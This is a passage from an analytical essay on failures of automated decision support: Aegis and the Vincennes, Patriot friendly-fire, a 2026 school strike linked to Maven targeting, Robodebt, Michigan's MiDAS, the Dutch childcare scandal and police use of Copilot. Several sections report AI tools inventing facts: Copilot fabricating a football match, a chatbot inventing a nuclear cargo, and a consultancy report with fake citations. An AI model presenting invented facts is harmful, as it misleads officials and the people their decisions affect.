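On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, believed he was defending the ship against an Iranian F-14 fighter.

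The Vincennes carried Aegis, which links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which compared the system's recordings with the crew's statements.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Transponder reply | Only a type of code that civil and military aircraft both use | Also a military code that they linked to Iranian F-14s |
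| Route | Inside the civil air corridor, a few miles from its centre line | Away from the line that airliners usually followed |

Aegis displayed the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and transponder reply, but the crew had to identify it. The inquiry does not support the claim, sometimes made, that the computer identified an airliner and the crew overruled it. Fogarty did conclude, however, that the system had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

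The crew thought they were repeating what Aegis showed, so they did not distrust it either. This makes the case a poor example of algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues use it to warn against rejecting correct information. Telling the crew to trust Aegis more would not have helped, because they already believed it was showing them a fighter.

The military code probably came from another aircraft. A transponder answers a radio query with a code, and a sailor had aimed the query at Bandar Abbas as the airliner took off. According to the inquiry, he probably left it aimed there while the airliner flew on, and picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. The equipment had detected a real signal, but he attributed it to the airliner.

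The altitude error is harder to explain. Aegis showed altitude as a number on a small screen and did not indicate whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to remember the previous number and compare. The inquiry recommended looking at ways to show this on the large displays. Some later analysts blame a change in the airliner's track number. The ship first gave the airliner one number, then the system replaced it with the one a nearby frigate was using and reassigned the old number to a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner. If that happened, the design contributed to the error, even though the system worked as designed.

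Fogarty put more weight on stress and expectation. The crew were in a gun battle and had heard that Iran had F-14s at Bandar Abbas. A year earlier, the captain of the US frigate Stark had not fired on an approaching Iraqi jet, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. A sailor looked for the flight in the airline timetables and missed it. One officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial. The crew also sent radio warnings, some on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive, and took the silence as a bad sign.

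The commander of the nearby frigate Sides, which was not in the gun battle, saw much the same data and judged that the aircraft was no threat. This suggests that the data were good enough for a calm reader, and that a display should be judged by how well people read it in combat.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, batteries of the ground-based Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

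The first accident involved a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, because of the way it was flying. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder but got no reply, probably because the transponder had lost power. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and believed a missile was heading for them. They fired, killing the Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams.

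The classification rules were too broad. They were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not on the threat from Iraq, so an ordinary descending jet could meet them. The crew's communications equipment had not yet arrived, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery. They had no wider picture of the sky that might have shown a friendly aircraft on its way home. They had also been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

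The inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had held fire a little longer. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile might have died in that time.

Two days later the pilot of a US F-16 received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile, then shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers to be ready, without meaning to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. If so, the system no longer needed the crew's approval to fire, and the crew had not realized it.

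The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in the war in a 2005 report. It counted eight of Patriot's nine engagements with Iraqi ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It criticised the poor performance of the transponder checks, a weakness that exercises had already revealed, and found that air defence units shared much less information than planners assumed. It also thought the crews relied too heavily on automatic operation.

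Of the 11 objects in these engagements, two were friendly aircraft. Patriot's error rate per sortie was low, but the base rate of missiles was also very low. By the board's figures, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,500 for every missile that Patriot engaged. Shooting down two aircraft in that many sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. The error rate for each look at an aircraft was lower still, because each sortie could pass several batteries.

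The main fault was therefore using Patriot outside its suitable domain. Engineers had developed it for heavy attacks, in which a slow reaction could be fatal and most things heading for the battery would be hostile. In Iraq it worked well against the few missiles that came, but nearly everything else in the sky was friendly. The missing transponder reply and the crew's trust in the system removed the two best chances of catching the mistake.

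Switching the automation off would have been risky, since a ballistic missile leaves people only minutes to respond. A narrower rule for anti-radiation missiles would have been much less risky, because Iraq posed little threat with such missiles.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab during Saturday morning classes. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). The first missile hit the lower floor, and shortly afterwards a second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next to it.

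The missiles therefore hit the place they were aimed at, and the mistake was in the choice of target. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, an Associated Press article on the 95.5 WSB site from July 2026, calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war.

Counts of the dead differ. In the first week, a separate UN panel cited reports that more than 160 children had been killed (TimesLIVE, 2026). In March, Iranian authorities put the total at 175 or more (Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026). Later counts are lower and more detailed. UN investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). Minab's prosecutor counted 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, although the categories he listed add up to 155. The UN's news service gives rounder figures of more than 150 dead, about 120 of them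 children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026).

### A record that nobody corrected

The school building had once been part of the base, which belongs to the navy of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Commercial satellite images suggest that by 2017 the school had been walled off from the base and had separate entrances, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the compound as a military site.

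In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a tool with no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times and nobody updated its entry. The system is built around a database from the 1980s that still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. US government auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

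The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the new walls had gone up, and may already have contained the evidence that the building had changed. To notice the change, a reviewer would have had to compare it with an even older image. A newer image might not have helped anyone who had already read "naval facility" in the database.

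Human Rights Watch, citing the same newspaper, reports that officers at US Central Command created the target's coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. As with the embassy in Belgrade, several reviews based on the same outdated record provide little more protection than a single review.

Commanders may also have received explicit warnings. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet and has a strong motive to stress American guilt, though the reporting is CNN's. A general notice to recheck old entries is also weaker than an alert about one building, and if hundreds of entries carried the same warning, staff could easily have come to treat it as routine.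 But commanders could no longer assume that the list was current, and somebody had to decide which entries to check first.

US doctrine offers an optional step for this, target vetting, in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is not publicly known whether anyone began the formal vetting.

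Few people were still assigned to look for civilians. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. If a careful check takes an hour, ten people working 40-hour weeks could check 1,000 sites in two and a half weeks, while one person would need 25 weeks. The hour is a guess, but it should be more than enough time to identify a school that has a website.

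### The pace of the opening strikes

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Wall Street Journal put the number for the first days at over 3,000, The Decoder reports. The Pentagon counted 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, so the first day's total was roughly three times the average. In November, Iran's UN envoy alleged that the US had used AI from Palantir and Anthropic to select some 2,000 targets in four days, according to NewsAgo's *Iran denounces U.S. use of AI in war* (2026).

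Bloomberg's sources believe that the pace of the first day left less time for additional confirmation. This is plausible, but dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, because many were buildings that staff could study months ahead. The Minab site had been a school for years. The pace did mean relying on 1,000 old entries at once. If only one in 200 of them was as wrong as the entry for Minab, five strikes would have hit the wrong kind of building on the first day.

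Because the war opened by surprise on a school morning, children were also in class when the building was struck. If the strike had come a few days later, the building might well have been empty.

### How much was AI to blame?

People suspected AI within days, partly because the Pentagon was then in a public dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude model was used in Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published by the news site Semafor in March, cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who instead blamed the analysts who build target lists before a war. They thought the compound had probably been on a list that the US had compiled over decades. According to the report, AI currently helps mostly with finding unknown or moving targets.

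Albergotti goes further and calls this an error that AI would be unlikely to make, because software can take in more information than people and a simple web search could have prevented the strike. The point about the web search is convincing, but the claim that AI would be unlikely to make the error is not, because AI was part of the process and did not catch it. Software that compares satellite images for changes existed, but in Albergotti's account, human reviewers checked targets in the last 24 to 48 hours and asked for that comparison only if they noticed something odd, so it could not catch changes when they noticed nothing.

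In September, Bloomberg published a different account from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Torpey, they said that staff fed the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list that used to take hours took minutes. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on the software and, for reasons that are unclear, expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence.

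If the officials are right, this was automation bias, because staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the record was sound, although Maven may never have checked for that kind of fault. On this account, the Minab accident combined wrong input with a misread output, and it could have happened without an image classifier failing.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. This is a good answer to the charge that Maven put a false fact into the record, but a weaker one to the charge that users misunderstood what Maven checked, because a supplier has some influence over what its customers believe and what its screens show. Public accounts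 do not reveal whether Maven displayed the date of the record or of the latest image next to its recommendation.

After the strike, Palantir added features that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the features had already caught some anomalies. The change shows that such checks were feasible, but it does not show that Palantir had promised them earlier.

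The two accounts conflict less than their headlines do, since a human failure to update the database in 2019 and misplaced trust in software in 2026 could both have happened. Where the accounts differ, Bloomberg's deserves more weight because it came six months later and from people closer to the inquiry. But all of these sources are anonymous, and they may have an interest in shifting blame, either from officers to a contractor's software or from the contractor to the officers' data. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some of them with high-level clearances at Central Command's headquarters.

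Claims about how many targets AI "selected" also don't establish how much it affected the attack on the school. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude inside Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents. "Suggested" could mean that software discovered a site, ranked it, or passed along an entry already on the list. The number of candidate targets is not public. If staff entered 1,050 and Maven recommended 1,000 of them, its recommendation hardly affected whether the school was attacked, but if they entered 10,000, its ranking may have been decisive.

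By contrast, software clearly produced the false information in another case Torpey mentions. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components on a Chinese-flagged ship. Nobody has reported anything similar at Minab.

### Investigations and the missing report

The Pentagon's inquiry began in March and by 11 March had reached a preliminary finding that the US was responsible because of a targeting mistake. President Trump nevertheless told reporters that month that Iran had probably hit the school with its own inaccurate weapons. Shalev reports that Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In June, Trump cited an investigation and said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose.

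Over 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth in March to ask about the role of Maven and other AI tools. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported that month that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

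The UN mission published its report in September. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. In the mission's view, the failure to update the databases and confirm the target was more than negligence, because the US knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. The mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes.

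This finding affects how far an outdated record can excuse a strike. Human Rights Watch points out that attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, so old data may explain a strike but does not by itself make it lawful.

The mission had stronger evidence about what happened on the ground than about what happened inside the headquarters. It used satellite images, video and expert advice, and interviewed 73 witnesses for a report that also covers Iran's repression of protesters. According to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran and that the findings capture only part of what happened. Shalev reports that they wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The investigators could establish what the missiles hit and how visible the school was, but they had to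 infer or leave open what particular officers knew and what Maven showed them.

The Pentagon's report, which officials told Bloomberg has been nearly complete for months, could contain the answers to those questions. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that it would not be released until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). As of early December, the report does not appear to be public.

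### What might have happened without AI

The false entry predated the use of Maven against Iran, and the site next to it was a real naval base. Planners working by hand from the same database would probably have listed the same building as a target. The US hit the Chinese embassy in 1999 in much the same way, without AI. A large opening attack does not require Maven either, since US forces fired hundreds of cruise missiles at Iraq in a single day in March 2003.

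So the school might well have been hit anyway. A slower process, though, might have produced a shorter list for the first day, with the school struck later or not at all. Staff who did not expect software to catch stale records might also have checked more of them by hand. But neither is certain. A planner with a paper file can also assume that somebody else has checked it, and people had seven years after the analyst's note to correct the entry themselves.

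More software, used to check targets, might have saved the children. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag doubtful sites for a person to examine. This would have been easy for Minab, because the school was on the map. It would work less well for a newly opened clinic or a cellar shelter, and an enemy could add false schools to a public map. The check would also need staff with time to examine the flagged sites. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the newspaper that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

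## Inquiries into automated decisions by civilian authorities

The Pentagon has kept its Minab report secret, but courts, auditors and parliaments have made civilian authorities disclose records of several of their own failures. These inquiries show how a computer's error ended up in a decision, and sometimes how often the computer was wrong. The software ranged from programs that did simple arithmetic to a chatbot.

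### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used tax records to look for welfare overpayments, some dating back to 2010. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office often knew only the total for the year. Unless the person supplied better evidence, the software divided the total evenly among the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported.

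Averaging could create a debt that a person did not owe. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lawfully claims benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. The software divides A$26,000 by 26, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. If the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (invented figures), the software cuts her entitlement to A$50. It counts the other A$450 as an overpayment in each of the 13 fortnights, and she receives a demand for A$5,850.

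Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay all year, so its suitable domain was steady earners. Peter Whiteford, a professor who analysed government data for the later inquiry, found that almost no welfare recipients had the stable income that averaging assumes. Whiteford had warned about the method in 2017 but thought then that officials "can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

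Officials had rarely used averaging before, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the result would be reliable, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an article in the Australian legal magazine LSJ. The government now planned to use averaging on more than 850,000 possible overpayments and collect over A$1 billion. By late 2016 it was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, LSJ reports. If a careful check took an hour, checking that many notices would have required 500 full-time staff.

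Under the Robodebt scheme, the government demanded A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’*. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with victims in 2020.

A royal commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal" and that people had been "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Officials had ignored advice that the scheme might be unlawful. Mothers told the commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The commission also considered the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm (IDM, *Robodebt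 report highlights automation risk*).

The data matching had some use, because a gap between tax records and reported income is a reasonable ground for asking someone to explain it. The harm came from treating the gap as a debt and leaving the person to disprove it, sometimes with payslips from six years earlier.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a US$47 million system that decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016), a state document described the system as designed to work efficiently and "without human intervention". Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a project helping unemployed workers, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS had replaced human adjudicators.

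The system could approve and pay a benefit, then later reverse the approval and demand the money back with penalties. Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. Claimants' lawyers said the software sent people questions about their claims and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. They also said it spread a worker's pay evenly over the weeks of a quarter, which is Robodebt's mistake on a smaller scale.

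According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that a data import fault often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed. A caseworker who opened such a file might have noticed the gap and asked for the missing record.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state reviewed some of these cases and found the accusation wrong in 93% of them. At least 20,000 people were wrongly accused. According to the Associated Press (2017), the 93% applies to cases that the computer decided, so it should not be extended to all flagged cases. In a later review of about 28,000 cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reached by May 2017 and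 confirmed 52.5%, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

If staff had played some part in most of the cases in the later review, human involvement may have roughly halved the error rate, but nearly half of the accusations were still false. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency promised in autumn 2015 that employees would double-check the system's findings.

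### Why simple rules still matter for AI

Neither system learned from data. Robodebt followed "a system of business rules", which the commission described as extremely rigid, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. In many cases no person made the decision, so the two were not decision support systems in the strict sense. They resemble decision support in which approval has become a formality.

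A machine-learning system can fail in the same way, by applying an assumption to people it does not fit while nobody looks at the individual case. But its mistakes are harder to expose, because a claimant cannot check a trained model's risk score the way anyone with a set of payslips could redo Robodebt's arithmetic and find the error. According to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), algorithms trained on data also behave less predictably than hand-coded ones and tend to absorb the biases in the data.

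Learned models also have an advantage over fixed rules, which make the same mistake for every person with irregular work. A model trained on properly investigated cases might learn that irregular earners seldom owe anything. That depends on the quality of the investigations, which was a weak point in the Netherlands.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit. From 2013 it used a machine-learning model to decide which applications to examine. Developers trained the model on past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1. An official then checked the applications with the highest scores. For part of the time, the model used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a factor. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this use of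 nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

The Netherlands had human review, which Australia and Michigan had removed, but Amnesty International found that the reviewers received no explanation of why a score was high, so they had to search the file for a problem. If they had known that a foreign nationality had raised the score, they could have discounted it.

The authority's own rules then made the consequences of small faults severe. Officials could stop payments while they investigated. If a parent had not paid their full share of the childcare costs, or could not prove that they had, officials could reclaim the whole year's benefit. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €100 short on their own contribution might have to repay all €10,000. Officials also classed many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which shut them out of ordinary repayment plans. The scandal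 harmed tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

The model was only part of the cause. Many families came under suspicion without a risk score, because investigators were pursuing the childcare agency they used. An accurate model would still have flagged honest parents with incomplete paperwork, and the system would have punished them like fraudsters. As with the thresholds and casualty limits in Gaza, how officials used a score mattered as much as how they obtained it.

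### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. In 2021 it began an experiment with Smart Check, a model meant to pick out social assistance applications that needed further investigation. The model used 15 data points and learned from historical cases, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, and an employee checked the applications it flagged.

The city also tested for bias. One way to do this is to compare how often the model flags honest applicants from different groups. If it flags 60 of 1,000 honest women and 40 of 1,000 honest men, honest women face unjustified investigations 50% more often than honest men. This test requires cases where someone has established whether the applicant was honest, so it is easier to run on old files than on new applications.

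An early version of Smart Check gave biased results, so the developers revised it. The register reported good results for the revised model on almost all sensitive characteristics, including age, country of birth and nationality. The city then ran a pilot on live applications. Some biases, including one against women, nevertheless appeared in the pilot, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, which presents an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city concluded that the model was neither fair nor effective, and scrapped it.

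Amsterdam checked its model for bias beforehand, but laboratory tests on old data did not predict how the model would behave with new applicants. The city still needed the pilot to find the remaining biases. Rotterdam dropped its own fraud-scoring algorithm after journalists exposed racial and gender bias. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that officials there could have identified the biases beforehand by examining the categories built into the algorithm. Amsterdam's experience weakens this argument, although such an examination would probably have caught the worst of Rotterdam's biases.

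Smart Check was a better way of finding the limits of a system's domain than anything in the Australian, Michigan or childcare cases, though it is sometimes described as a failure because the city spent years on a model it could not use. The harm stayed small because the city decided what it would measure before it depended on the result. The city also released several versions of the model and data on its performance, so outsiders could check its reasons for stopping. Dropping the model did not by itself make the process fair, since caseworkers who choose whom to investigate have biases of their own.

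### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without visiting fans. A safety advisory group, in which the city council, police and other bodies advise on events, had decided to keep them out, mainly on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. Police later told the group in a report that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. Microsoft Copilot, an assistant based on a language model, had generated the false claim.

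In a police operation, the gold commander has overall charge and the silver commander does the planning. The table shows how the false match passed through the force, based mostly on a letter by its then chief constable, Guildford (2026).

| Date | Who received the false match | What they did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | Intelligence manager, from Copilot | Emailed it to the silver commander the same day |
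| September | Silver commander | Noted it in the operational plan |
| 17 September | Senior officers at the first gold meeting | Heard it in the intelligence manager's briefing |
| 23–24 October | Safety advisory group | Received it in the written police report |

Nobody who handled the claim looked up the fixture, although a check would have taken a minute and shown that West Ham were in a different European competition that season. By the time the match reached the safety group, it had appeared in a plan and a briefing, all based on one search, and it carried the authority of the police. The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, found in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that some of the report's material had bypassed the unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no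 part in preparing the report.

The invented match did less damage than the errors in the police's account of disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. The match involved no accusation against anyone, and the police relied much more on the Amsterdam account. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, cites confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot. The police had written that Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

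People made some of the errors without using software. The report gave the number of Dutch officers deployed as 5,000. Dutch commanders told Cooke that they had deployed 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". The officer who had spoken to the Dutch police by video had thrown away his handwritten notes, so nobody could check what they had told him.

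Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits a view one already holds. This probably explains why the Copilot answers went unchallenged. The commanders already believed that Maccabi fans were violent, and somebody might have checked the source if the claim had been that the fans were peaceful.

It is much less clear that Copilot caused the ban. The safety group made its decision on 16 October, a week before it received the report that named the match, and Cooke found that the police briefing that day had not repeated the errors. But on 10 October the gold commander had sent the group's chair a letter containing false claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search, and Cooke thinks the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation. The police also had genuine reasons for concern, including intelligence that some local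 people were planning to arm themselves, so they might well have recommended a ban without Copilot.

The safety group could also have stopped the errors. Its chair asked for a clearer rationale after its first meeting, and later for information "robust and capable of carrying the weight" that the group would put on it. The MPs concluded that the group still challenged the police too little, given that the events in Amsterdam were publicly documented. Its requests for more evidence may have made matters worse, because they gave officers who had already made up their minds a reason to look for stronger claims.

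The force took more than a month to correct its account of where the match came from. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the source was "social media scraping", and on 6 January that it was a Google search and that the force did not use AI. According to his letter, he learned about Copilot on 9 January. The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, but others in the force already knew about Copilot by 6 January. Its use appears to have been unauthorised, so the person who used it had little reason to mention it.

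The force suspended Copilot, and the suspension was still in place in March, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). In August the police watchdog, IOPC (2026), announced an investigation into Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The watchdog had not yet reached a verdict. The inspectorate's final report in September recommended quality checks on any intelligence that staff produce with AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

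In 2025, an Australian government department accepted and published a report containing a similar error. The report, by the consultancy Deloitte, reviewed software that automatically penalises welfare recipients. It cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from the judgment in a Robodebt case. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. An academic who knew the field spotted the false references after publication, and Deloitte agreed to refund some of its fee.

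### How the errors came to light

Outsiders exposed most of these faults, usually after years. Australian tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the scheme ran until November 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out. Each ruling cancelled one person's debt but left the method in place. First-level welfare decisions were not routinely published, so later claimants could not rely on them. A case in the Federal Court, where a government loss would apply to everyone, ended the practice. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing important first-level decisions and bringing them to senior officials' attention.

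In Michigan, an audit found that the agency had upheld its fraud findings in only 8% of appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) calls this a 92% error rate, but people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who do not, so appeals alone could not establish how often the system was wrong. Appeals could also miss innocent people, because the agency notified many of the accused so badly that they could not appeal in time. Only the state's review of the cases gave a reliable figure.

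Dutch parents went to court, but for years this did not help them. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the rule on reclaiming the whole benefit. Persistent lawyers, journalists and members of parliament did more than the judges to expose the scandal.

Another limitation of appeals is that they reveal only false positives, because nobody appeals when the software misses a fraud. To find missed cases, an auditor has to examine a random sample of the claims that the system passed.

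Despite their faults, these routes let civilians challenge decisions, which people on a target list cannot do. A claimant learns of the accusation by letter and can produce a payslip, and a court can order the money repaid. Michigan could reopen thousands of cases because the files still existed and the facts were mostly about wages. Someone whom software has wrongly labelled a fighter is not told before a strike and cannot appeal afterwards. Relatives can complain, but the armed force holds the records, and the strike may have destroyed the evidence.

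Without appeals to reveal errors, an army would have to look for its own mistakes. It could check a random sample of recommendations, including those its officers rejected, against fresh information. The civilian record suggests that goodwill is not enough to ensure this, since Australian officials continued the Robodebt scheme despite tribunal rulings and legal advice against it. Terry Carney, who ruled against Robodebt as a tribunal member in 2017, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

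## Nuclear warning and command

A government cannot call back nuclear missiles it fires because of a false warning, whereas a welfare agency can repay someone its software wrongly accused. The government may also have only minutes to discover that the warning is false. In the best-known false alarms, people disbelieved the warning, usually because they had information that it lacked. AI could help people find such information faster, but it could also give them a convincing assessment that omits it.

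### From detection to launch order

A nuclear command system has to carry out a leader's order even during an attack, and prevent any launch the leader has not ordered. Satellites and radars detect missiles, and staff judge whether a launch threatens their country. Advisers then present the leader with nuclear strike options that planners have usually prepared long beforehand. If the leader chooses one, a communications network carries the order to the missile, submarine and bomber crews, with codes to prove it is genuine.

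AI could be used at every step of nuclear warning and command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a meeting where more than 60 specialists discussed eight groups of uses: research, monitoring, advice to leaders, planning, communications, maintenance, force management and force direction. They thought research might be among the less risky uses, while decision support could carry extreme risks. This fits the conditions for a suitable domain, since software that predicts radar faults can meet them but software that infers an adversary's intentions mostly cannot.

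### What is public about three countries

The United States has published the most about its nuclear warning and command systems. Its early-warning systems already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, and people interpret the results. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile.

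In September the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) invited bids for a more ambitious tool. According to DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, the software should combine satellite images, radar, video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the screen within five seconds, ideally two. Alerts should carry confidence scores and may go to an analyst or directly into automated workflows.

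The call for bids does not mention nuclear command. The results would plausibly reach the officers who advise the president on a nuclear attack, since those officers need to know about missile launches, but this is conjecture. It is clearer that the US military wants AI to inform nuclear decisions in some way. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

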